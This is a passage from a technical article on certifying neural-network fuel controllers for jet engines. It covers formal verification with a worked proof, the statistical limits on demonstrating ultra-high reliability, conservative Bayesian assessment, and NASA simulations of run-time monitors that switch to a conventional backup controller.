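| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Whether the data include restarts at high altitude |

Data completeness is the one property on the FAA's list that nobody can measure by examining the finished network, so even this list includes some of the process that learning assurance covers. Precision and expected error are usually averages, but an engine maker needs to know the worst case. A network could be within 0.1% of the right fuel flow almost everywhere and still cause a surge at one combination of speed and pressure.

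### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Measurements also need an argument that connects them to safety. The FAA and NASA have been exploring one based on the Overarching Properties, three properties that a safe product should have however its developers built it:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the product does what its developers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
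- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

The function that closes the fuel valve during an overspeed shows the difference between intent, correctness and innocuity. It lacks intent if nobody specified what happens when both speed sensors fail. It lacks correctness if the programmer wrote "either sensor, but not both". It lacks innocuity if leftover test code could hold the valve open in flight.

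In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a hypothetical level A system. The FAA sponsored the study, and most of the team came from the engine maker GE Aerospace. In their design, neural networks use camera images after touchdown to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing. The study sets out a general argument for each property and lists the premises a manufacturer would have to support with evidence.

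Innocuity caused the most difficulty, and the FAA also calls it the largest challenge for AI. A reviewer can find and delete leftover code, but can't identify the part of a network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore ask for a list of every way the network could contribute to harm. Developers must then address each one with a requirement on the network's software or on the equipment downstream.

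One failure on that list is a wrong answer to a valid image that differs from the training images. The network can't detect this mistake, so the design has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. But if the three networks were wrong in the same way, they would agree, and this check would miss the error. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that a list of failures is complete, and that challenging questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate their arguments.

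For a small enough network, it may be possible to show innocuity more directly, by proving that no input in the declared domain produces a dangerous command. Such a proof would remove the need to explain what each weight does.

### A proof by hand

Consider a made-up controller with two inputs. The fan-speed shortfall $e$ runs from 0, when the fan is on target, to 1, when the engine is idling and the pilot wants full thrust. The core speed $n$ runs from 0 at idle to 1 at its maximum. The network has two hidden units, and its output $W$ is a fuel flow in kilograms per second:

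$$h_1 = \max(0,\ e+n), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ e-n)$$

$$W = 0.1 + 0.5\,h_1 - 0.4\,h_2$$

The unit $h_2$ reduces the fuel command when the shortfall is large and the core is still slow, which is when too much fuel could stall the compressor. Suppose that in the slowest fifth of the core-speed range, the command must stay below 0.5 to avoid a stall and above 0.08 to keep the flame lit. The proof must cover every $e$ from 0 to 1 and every $n$ from 0 to 0.2.

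The simplest method pushes these ranges through the network. The sum $e+n$ lies between 0 and 1.2, and so does $h_1$. The difference $e-n$ lies between −0.2 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The most fuel comes from the largest $h_1$ and the smallest $h_2$:

$$W \le 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.4 \times 0 = 0.7$$

The same reasoning gives a minimum of −0.3. Both bounds are true, but they prove nothing useful because treating the two units separately ignores the connection between them. The unit $h_1$ reaches 1.2 only when $e$ is 1, and $h_2$ is then at least 0.8.

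A better method keeps the formulas and substitutes numbers only at the end. Since $\max(0, z)$ is never less than $z$, $h_2$ is at least $e-n$. In this region $h_1$ is exactly $e+n$. Therefore

$$W \le 0.1 + 0.5(e+n) - 0.4(e-n) = 0.1 + 0.1e + 0.9n \le 0.38$$

This proves that no combination of inputs in the region, including the infinitely many never tested, can produce a command above 0.38.

The lower limit requires an upper bound on $h_2$. A straight line that rises from 0 at $e-n=-0.2$ to 1 at $e-n=1$ lies on or above $h_2$ throughout, and substituting it gives

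$$W \ge 0.1 + 0.5(e+n) - 0.4 \times \frac{e-n+0.2}{1.2} \ge 0.033$$

That is less than 0.08, so the proof fails, although the controller may still be safe. We can fix this by splitting the problem at the point where $h_2$ switches on. When $e$ is at least $n$, the output is exactly $0.1 + 0.1e + 0.9n$. When $e$ is less than $n$, $h_2$ is zero and the output is $0.1 + 0.5e + 0.5n$. Neither can fall below 0.1, which proves the lower limit too.

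The coefficient of $e$ is positive in both formulas, so a larger shortfall never reduces the fuel flow. This rules out one cause of the thrust "inversions" that the FAA looks for. The largest coefficient of $n$ is 0.9, so a flicker of 0.001 in the core-speed signal changes the fuel flow by at most 0.0009, or less than 1% of the lowest possible flow. This sensitivity is on the FAA's list, and the formulas give a guaranteed worst case for it instead of a sample.

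### What verification tools can handle

Automated tools use the same methods on larger networks. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe how these methods are usually combined. The tool computes straight-line bounds through the whole network and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into pieces, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating a unit's on and off states separately. It continues until it has proved the property for every piece or found a counterexample. A network with 100 hidden units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on-off patterns, so the method is practical only if the bounds cover nearly all of them at once.

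The classic test case is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Researchers proved the first properties of these networks in 2017, a landmark at the time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 sets of benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. The largest network in the competition classifies images and has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Its inclusion doesn't mean that tools can prove much about it, but the fuel-flow network, with six inputs and 2,951 parameters, is smaller than a single ACAS Xu network.

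Tools can also check more kinds of properties than before. To prove that a larger shortfall never brings less fuel, a tool has to compare two runs of the same network. The competition's standard format couldn't express this until a new version came out in 2026. That year's benchmarks include a set on this kind of property, called monotonicity, using ACAS Xu networks.

Verification tools can contain errors. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes benchmarks designed to catch tools that "prove" false statements. An AI coding assistant wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months. A manufacturer would have to qualify such a tool, or check its proofs independently, before a regulator could rely on it.

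Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while an engine computer works with a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on this in 2026 but could not remove the problem for results very close to a limit. The made-up controller has a margin of 0.12 kilograms per second below its upper limit, 15 times the rounding step in the earlier 8-bit example. A proof with a margin of only 0.001 kilograms per second might not hold for the installed software.

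### Safe commands can still produce an unsafe engine

Even a perfect proof about the network does not cover how the engine responds to its commands. Suppose a controller adds 0.02 kilograms of fuel per second for each percentage point the fan is below its target speed, and removes the same amount for each point above it. On one engine, each extra 0.01 kilograms per second raises the fan speed by 0.25 points before the next command. If the fan is 4 points too slow, the controller adds 0.08 kilograms per second and the fan gains 2 points, so the shortfall halves at each step.

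On a more responsive engine, each extra 0.01 raises the speed by 1.05 points. The same 0.08 increase now adds 8.4 points, so the fan overshoots its target by 4.4. The next correction leaves it 4.8 points too slow, and the one after that 5.3 too fast. The swings keep growing, although every command so far has been modest. The controller is the same on both engines, so any proof about the controller alone holds for both, including this unstable one.

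Paul and colleagues likewise conclude that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical uses. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying a network from verifying a control system whose requirements concern the state of the machine under control. Verifying the control system, known as closed-loop verification, needs a mathematical model of the machine. A verification tool starts with a range for each quantity that describes the engine's condition, such as the two shaft speeds. It bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in those ranges, uses the engine model to bound the engine's condition one step later, and repeats. Each step adds some overestimation, which can accumulate until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

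Akinwande and colleagues tested a new tool, CLIPPER, and five others on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. These are some of CLIPPER's results:

| System | Quantities describing its state | Time steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | Proved in 865 seconds |
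| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not solved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not solved |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, more than any other tool. In four of the 12, the stated requirement was false, and solving the problem meant calculating which states the system could reach. The requirement was true in the other eight, and CLIPPER proved it in six. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking problems. The docking problem has only four state variables, so size alone does not reliably indicate how hard a problem is.

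None of the 12 systems is an engine. A turbofan model with two shaft speeds, a valve position, a combustor pressure and a few metal temperatures would probably fall within the range of sizes in the table. But a five-second acceleration with 50 commands a second takes 250 steps, five times as many as the longest of these problems.

To avoid following the engine for so long, engineers can look for a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If they prove that it falls in one step from every state in a region, they can often conclude that the engine will never leave that region. In the example with two engines, the size of the speed error is such a quantity for the first engine but not for the second. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes two sets of problems of this general kind, with two to six inputs.

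### Why an engine suits this method better than a camera

An engine controller has few inputs, and each has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "core speed between 60% and 75%" and know exactly which inputs the proof covers. The requirements are also easy to state as formulas, since they concern speeds, temperatures and fuel flows.

A tool can prove that an image-recognition network still recognises a particular photograph of a runway if no pixel changes by more than 1%, but the proof covers only images almost identical to that photograph. It doesn't cover the same runway in the rain, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values are pictures of wet runways. Paul and colleagues list a related problem, how to define an abnormal image, as an open question.

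Their own network shows how much developers may have to give up to make a network verifiable. They cropped each image, removed the colour and reduced it to a grid of 8 by 16 brightness values so that they could analyse the network with a verification tool. The version trained on images from all conditions had an error score between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. A version trained only on morning images scored 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night. An average error therefore means little without a list of the conditions in which it was measured, and for a camera no such list can be complete.

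An engine controller has this problem too. The margin to stall depends on blade wear and the heat soaking through the metal, neither of which a sensor measures directly. But engineers can set ranges for these quantities and include them in the proof, which they can't do with every possible view of a runway.

### Is the proof about the right engine?

A proof shows that a network meets a specification when it controls a model of the engine. If the specification leaves out a hazard, or the model is wrong, the engine can still surge even though the proof is valid. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the general point that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system. A simulator that places the stall line slightly too high would undermine a proof just as it would undermine learning assurance.

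Defenders of proof usually argue that it at least forces engineers to write down their assumptions, where other people can check them. The Overarching Properties assess the specification separately, under intent, so a manufacturer can't present evidence of correctness as evidence that the specification is right. Conventional controls also depend on models and written requirements. An acceleration table derived from a faulty stall line would be just as dangerous as a network that learned from it.

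A stronger reply is that the proof doesn't have to assume one exact engine. Akinwande and colleagues' method allows for a bounded disturbance at every step, which engineers can use to represent errors in the model. In the example with two engines, let $g$ be the fraction of the speed error that one correction removes, so that each step multiplies the error by $1-g$. The first engine has a $g$ of 0.5 and the second has a $g$ of 2.1. If tests show that $g$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9 for every engine in the fleet, then no step can leave more than 70% of the error, and ten steps leave less than 3%. If the range had to include 2.1, the proof would correctly fail, because the second engine's error grows by 10% at each step.

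Allowing for more uncertainty about the engine reduces performance. If the true stall line could be anywhere within a wide band, the controller has to stay below the lowest possible position, which gives up much of the performance that justified using a learned controller. Allowing a range of values also covers only errors in quantities that the model contains. If the model leaves out the heat that a hot engine returns to the air in its compressor, ranges on the other quantities are not guaranteed to cover the resulting error.

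Tests on real engines therefore remain necessary, and other engine rules, such as those on endurance testing, require some anyway. Proof and testing complement each other quite well, because the tests only have to establish that real engines stay within the assumed ranges, and the proof covers the combinations between the test points. How much evidence of each kind a regulator should demand is still an open question. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino et al., 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, includes formal methods among the relevant evidence but doesn't specify how much is sufficient at each level of criticality. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA said that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

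## The case that the highest assurance level is out of reach

An argument from 1993 suggests that no method of approving highly critical learned systems could be based on measured reliability. Butler and Finelli made it at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Both papers are about ordinary software, so the argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to neural networks.

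Littlewood and Strigini had in mind a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They don't consider this excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets the target.

### How long a test would take

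A program with an error in it fails whenever the wrong inputs arrive. Since the inputs arrive unpredictably, Butler and Finelli treat the failures as random events with a constant rate $\lambda$. The chance of getting through $t$ hours without a failure is then

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, testers need a test so long that a controller failing at that rate would have only a 1% chance of passing. Setting the expression to 0.01 gives

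$$t = \frac{\ln(100)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{4.6}{\lambda}$$

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours | One engine running non-stop | 1,000 engines running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 46 million | 5,300 years | 5.3 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 4.6 billion | 530,000 years | 530 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required time by 44%, and that assumes nobody changes the software afterwards.

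Developers normally do change the software, and Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether the trend of improvement could support a stronger claim. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Returns diminish because the frequent faults show up first, leaving those that testing rarely finds.

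### What simulation adds

Simulation makes the required test hours practical. If 10,000 processors each ran an engine model at 100 times real speed, they would finish 4.6 billion hours in about six months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looked back after 20 years, agreed that cheap computing had eased this part of the problem. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the program that judges whether each response was right.

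Every simulated hour shares the simulator's errors. If the simulated stall line is too high, a controller that would surge a real engine will still pass after four billion simulated hours.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for how much such doubts matter. If assessors have confidence $c$ that a safety claim is true, the probability of an accident on the next flight is at most

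$$c\,q_{low} + (1-c)\,q_{high}$$

where $q_{low}$ is the claimed probability and $q_{high}$ is the worst plausible one if the claim is wrong. In their example, the assessors are 99% sure of a claim of one in a billion, and the probability is at worst one in 1,000 otherwise. The result is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claim. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. A manufacturer that is 99% sure of its simulator would therefore gain almost nothing from a longer simulation, and would do better to measure the stall line on more real compressors.

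### What a fleet can show about its engines

Experience in service doesn't depend on a simulator. Suppose 1,000 twin-engined aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. Together they accumulate 6 million engine hours a year. An engine control that just met the target for loss of thrust control would have 60 such events in that time, which is plenty for measuring a rate. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

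The claim that no aircraft will lose all its engines at once is much harder to test. Engines that share their software don't count as separate trials, so the fleet accumulates only 3 million aircraft hours a year. The fleet would need about 1,500 years without such a failure to support a rate of one in a billion.

Butler and Finelli use an example to show how easily testers could miss a tendency for separately written programs to fail together. Two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, so if they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent. Independence is even harder to justify for engines that run identical software.

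Most hours in service are also spent in cruise, where little happens. If one flight in 100,000 includes an engine restart at high altitude, and the fleet makes 1.5 million flights a year, there will be only about 15 such restarts a year to learn from. Partly for such reasons, *CUBICS* (2026) estimates separate failure probabilities for different situations when assessing machine-learning components.

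### What happens to the record after retraining

All these hours apply to only one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it could be. They see no way to become confident in a fix except by running the corrected program for a long time.

Engineers who patch a conventional program can show which lines changed and which requirements those lines serve. Retraining the fuel-flow network may change all 2,951 weights and offsets, including those that affect how it behaves in conditions the old version handled perfectly. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report on machine learning by engineers from Airbus, Boeing, GE Aviation, the FAA, NASA and others, recommends recertifying every such update before it goes into service. A manufacturer that retrained its controller each year might never build up a useful service record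 for any version.

### Conventional software fails the same test

If these arguments ruled out learned controllers, they would also rule out every FADEC now flying. Level A software has never met this statistical standard. Littlewood and Strigini quote an early edition of DO-178 that sets no numerical requirement, on the grounds that methods for estimating the probability of software errors were not good enough for certification. *Design for validation* quotes a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified.

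Littlewood and Strigini thought this practice did not inspire confidence. By 2011, they noted with some frustration, others were citing their argument to defend it, on the grounds that regulators can't reasonably demand an impossible demonstration. What reason is there to trust conventional software that doesn't also apply to a learned controller?

According to AVSI, the existing methods have proved very effective at limiting design errors, so it is arguably justified to leave software out of the failure-rate calculations. But AVSI found no methods that gave equal confidence in learned software.

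That was a fair judgement in 2020, but it applies less well to a small engine controller than to a camera system. The report's main example of what proof tools could handle was a network with 300 hidden units, and the fuel-flow network has 100. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software is hard to test because a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output. The fuel-flow network contains only sums and maximums, so its output has no jumps. If its sensitivity had a proven limit, each test could also be used to bound the output for nearby inputs. But the engine can change abruptly, as it does when the compressor surges.

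Conventional software keeps one clear advantage, which is its history. Littlewood and Strigini ask how much a successful history is worth. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous projects, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After twenty successful projects, the rule gives a 95% chance that the next one will succeed. With no previous projects, it gives 50%. The rule assumes that the projects are alike and that somebody knows which ones succeeded, but nobody knows which ones met a target of one failure in a billion hours. The service record of conventional engine controls is therefore good evidence that their software is reliable, but not that it meets that target.

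### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such background evidence with test results. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presented an early version. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors rarely have grounds for so much detail. In the conservative version, they state only what they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those statements.

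Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor wants to claim a failure rate of at most $p$, and is already confident to degree $\theta$ that the developers achieved a stricter goal, $\varepsilon$. In the least favourable case, the true rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ if the assessor is right and only just above $p$ otherwise, because a much higher rate would soon reveal itself. Reaching confidence $c$ then takes a failure-free test of

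$$t = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million given only 10% prior confidence.

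Applied to engine software at 99% confidence, with a goal 100 times stricter than the claim, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the software meets the goal | Hours to claim 1 in 100,000 | Hours to claim 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 690,000 | 6.9 billion |
| 50% | 460,000 | 4.6 billion |
| 90% | 240,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 98% | 71,000 | 710 million |

Prior evidence shortens the time needed to establish the easier claim, but the harder claim would still take too long. Even with 98% prior confidence, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need more than 200 years to establish it. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, that confidence would require 48 earlier learned engine controls, all known to have met the stricter goal. The first learned engine control would start at 50% confidence, at which prior evidence saves no time.

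The same method can show how much of a controller's record still counts after retraining. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles needed to assess a car from scratch because that assessment assumed 90% confidence in the stricter goal, whereas the new version starts with only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

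A manufacturer would therefore want strong evidence that retraining had done no harm. It could prove the same safety properties for the original and retrained networks, and perhaps a limit on how far their fuel commands can differ.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied the easier problem of an unchanged car that moves to new conditions. In their example, an assessor who is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse can use 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions in place of about 120 from the new ones. They leave changes to the system itself for future work.

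Conservative methods can still mislead. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points out that an assumption that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, and that even slight dependence between successive failures can matter a great deal. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that data that don't distinguish between types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. An engine log that records only "thrust fault" would have this weakness, because thrust stuck high and thrust stuck low are very different hazards.

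### Evidence that there is nothing to find

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that careful development supports the claim that a program has no dangerous faults, because good practice aims to remove faults altogether, but gives little evidence for any particular failure rate. A program without dangerous faults won't fail dangerously in a billion hours or any longer period. The probability of a dangerous failure over the program's whole life therefore can't exceed the probability that it has a dangerous fault.

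This approach helps simple software most, since reviewers can plausibly claim to have found every fault in a short program. It may also help a small network, because a proof that covers the whole declared domain is evidence that a kind of fault is absent. More testing of the network would not settle the remaining doubts about such a proof. This approach cannot help a network too large to prove anything useful about.

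But this doesn't produce a number for either kind of software. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects the statistics needed to calculate one, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

### Asking less of the controller

Butler and Finelli saw two options, which were to lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to stop trying to measure reliability. "Neither option is very appealing," they wrote. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite draft British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from ever assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

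A second line of defence also reduces the risk if a safety claim is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of new airliner types meet their claim of one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. Someone boarding a new type, with no other information about it, would face about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. If other evidence guaranteed that even the bad types had no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, which Strigini calls a backup claim, the chance would fall to about 1 in 100,000. A monitor and a conventional controller could support such a claim for a learned engine control.

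Strigini is sceptical about safety claims for any new system, not just learned ones. Paul and colleagues' 2026 runway study comes closest to a defence of learned components at level A, but even its design doesn't rely on the networks alone.

The most optimistic reply is Bishop (2013), *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, which argues that a system can be safer than tests of its software alone would show. Bishop (2016), *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, later summarized the argument and gave three conditions: the wider system has a fallback that prevents disaster, the software has few dangerous faults, and engineers usually fix a fault once it appears. Under these conditions, the initial failure rate matters little in the long run. Suppose a controller has five dangerous faults, each fix works 80% of the time, and the fallback prevents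 disaster in 99 cases out of 100. Each fault appears 1.25 times on average before it is fixed, so the expected number of disasters over the fleet's whole life is about 0.06, however quickly the faults appear.

Each condition is harder to meet with a learned controller. Nobody knows how to count the dangerous faults in a network, and fixing one usually means retraining, which may create new ones. The fallback also has to survive the fault, so if both engines run the same network, neither is a dependable fallback for the other, and each needs its own fallback.

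## Can a monitor detect a bad command in time?

A backup controller is useful only if it takes over in time. In the earlier formula for the rate of hazardous events, an alarm that comes too late counts as a miss, so the probability $m$ depends on the monitor's speed as well as its accuracy. NASA and Barron Associates have tested monitors on a simulated turbofan twice. In both tests, the monitor checked NASA's controller that estimates thrust with a Kalman filter, and the backup was a conventional controller of engine pressure ratio (EPR).

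### A monitor with twelve limits

In 2014 Wong, Schierman and colleagues, in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, gave the monitor six limits on the condition of the engine:

| Quantity | Limit | What the limit guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | Below 4,200 rpm | Structural damage |
| Core speed | Below 12,200 rpm | Structural damage |
| Pressure leaving the high-pressure compressor | Below 433 psi | Structural damage |
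| Stall margin, high-pressure compressor | Above 15% | Stall |
| Stall margin, low-pressure compressor | Above 6% | Stall |
| Ratio of fuel flow to combustor pressure | Above 17 ratio units | Flame-out |

These limits were tighter than those in the protection logic so that the monitor would switch controllers before the protection logic had to override the fuel flow. The monitor had to use estimates for the two stall margins.

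The other six limits applied to the Kalman filter's residuals, which are the differences between the sensors' actual readings and the values the filter calculates for them. The monitor switched to the backup if the residual exceeded 1% for either shaft speed, or for the temperature or pressure at the exit of either the high-pressure compressor or the low-pressure turbine.

Reverting from the advanced controller to the backup also changed the protection logic. The logic stopped using the filter's estimate of the stall margin to guard against stall and went back to the usual acceleration table.

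In early runs, monitored values often crossed a limit for a moment and came straight back. If every spike had switched control to the backup for the rest of the flight, the aircraft would have needlessly lost its advanced controller. Wong and colleagues therefore let the advanced controller return once all the values had stayed within their limits for one second.

### A sensor that read 500 rpm too low

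One test simulated cruise at 30,000 feet and Mach 0.7. Twelve seconds into the run, the researchers made the fan-speed sensor read 500 rpm too low, an error equal to about 12% of the monitor's fan-speed limit. From 15 to 20 seconds they moved the throttle forward.

The first test ran without a check on the residuals. The estimated stall margin crossed its limit at 16 or 17 seconds, four or five seconds after the fault began, and the monitor switched control to the backup. At about 18 seconds it switched back, then returned to the backup about a second later. This switching continued for most of the run and made the fan speed oscillate. The alarms didn't coincide with the times when the true stall margin was low, because the bad sensor had corrupted the estimate.

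The switching continued because the backup brought the engine within every limit, which hid the fault from the monitor. After a second, the monitor gave control back to a controller that was still faulty.

Residuals persist after the backup takes over, because the filter's calculation still differs from the bad sensor's reading whichever controller is running the engine. When the researchers turned on the residual check, the alarm came earlier and the backup stayed in control for most of the run, with only two brief returns to the advanced controller. Wong and colleagues suggest that a tighter residual limit would have prevented those two returns, or that the monitor could keep the backup in control permanently after three or four switches.

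This is good evidence for checking residuals, but not every learned controller produces them. The fuel-flow network from the earlier examples outputs a fuel flow and makes no prediction that a monitor could compare with a sensor reading. Its manufacturer would have to add a separate engine model for the monitor. A network inside an onboard engine model, like the one Zheng, Liu and colleagues built, would be easier to check because it already predicts the engine's behaviour.

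### Errors inside the estimator

The 2014 study also tested programming mistakes. The researchers reversed a sign in one of two places in the Kalman filter, phasing the error in over five seconds. They admit that these mistakes are contrived and that ordinary checks would find them, but used them to represent subtler errors in more complicated software.

In all four cases (two errors, each at take-off and in cruise), the residuals quickly passed 1% and the monitor reverted to the backup. The runs without a monitor show what it prevented:

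- At take-off, one error drove the engine up to its compressor-pressure limit, where the protection logic took over.
- The same error in cruise made the protection logic alternate between its lowest and highest permitted fuel flows, changing over nearly every ten seconds.
- The other error made the engine oscillate at take-off and produced smaller, faster oscillations in cruise.

The take-off oscillation is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on the protection logic to contain a bad controller. The logic set the fuel ceiling using the faulty filter's estimate of stall margin, so the ceiling rose and fell with the estimate and the error reached the engine. A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the protection logic independent of anything the untrusted controller calculates, but it loses some of the performance that a better stall-margin estimate offers.

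In the simulations, some errors also pushed the engine towards a limit so fast that it crossed the limit after the monitor had switched to the backup controller, because heavy shafts keep their momentum. The monitor's limits therefore need a margin for this overshoot. One simulated take-off also produced two false alarms in its first 20 seconds, before the researchers had introduced the error or moved the throttle. Even one false alarm per flight would cause far more transfers to a reduced-capability backup than regulators accept.

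### Too little fuel breaks no limit

A command within every limit can still leave the aircraft short of thrust. If the fuel flow falls gradually but stays above the minimum that prevents a flame-out, the shafts slow down, the parts cool and the compressor moves away from stall, so nothing triggers the protection logic.

Schierman and colleagues tested this kind of fault in 2018. They had reviewed records of engine malfunctions, in which compressor surge at take-off was prominent and loss of power was another leading cause. They therefore simulated a take-off in which the throttle moved from idle to maximum between 5 and 15 seconds. The healthy advanced controller reached 90% of its final thrust at about 10 seconds, and the backup at about 17. They then introduced three faults:

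| Fault in the advanced controller | Protection logic | Change to the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden large increases in the fuel command | Held the fuel within limits | None |
| Steady reduction in the fuel command from 15 seconds | Did not engage | At about 24 seconds |
| Sluggish response to the throttle | Did not engage | At 15 seconds |

Without the protection logic, the first fault would have made the compressor surge immediately. With it, the engine behaved almost normally, and nobody would have noticed the fault unless the monitor also examined the controller's commands, as Schierman and colleagues recommend. But their healthy advanced controller also commanded more fuel than the logic allowed, both during the acceleration and at steady full power. A monitor that treated every such command as a fault would have rejected a working controller.

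To catch the second fault, the monitor compared the engine's EPR with the value the backup would have reached at the same throttle setting. It reverted to the backup when the actual EPR fell below 90% of that value, which took about nine seconds. An airliner near take-off speed covers more than 600 metres in that time.

A 10% fall in EPR also takes an engine more than 10% of the way to idle, because the ratio is still near 1 at idle. If an engine has an EPR of 1.5 at full power and 1.0 at idle, a fall to 1.35 takes it 30% of the way. By the time the monitor acted, this engine would probably be producing less than the 90% of rated thrust that regulators require. Regulators don't count faults that a backup covers safely, but it would be hard to argue that this delay was safe on a short runway.

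For the sluggish controller, the monitor switched to the backup when the EPR fell behind the curve that the backup had followed in its own take-off. This happened ten seconds after the throttle began to move, long after the healthy advanced controller would have delivered most of the thrust. The comparison was also easier than it would be in flight, because the researchers could simulate the same take-off with each controller. For use in flight, they propose storing the backup's expected performance in maps that the monitor looks up. Those maps would be part of the trusted system and would have to be correct for each altitude, temperature and engine age.

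### Why the change of controller was smooth

In the second and third tests, thrust recovered without a jolt or overshoot once the backup took over. The backup had been running in shadow mode throughout.

A backup controller of this kind computes part of its fuel command from a running total of past errors, which it needs to hold the engine steady. In a hypothetical case, an engine at take-off power needs 1.2 kilograms of fuel per second, and the running total supplies nearly all of that command. If the backup started with an empty total, its first command could be close to idle, and the fuel flow would dip sharply before recovering. If the backup had been running all along without its total being corrected, the total could have grown far too large, because the backup's commands had no effect on the error they were meant to remove. Designers therefore have to keep the total consistent with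 the fuel the engine is getting.

Schierman and colleagues say they believe the change was smooth because the backup was already running in parallel. This is plausible, but they present no run in which the backup started from cold.

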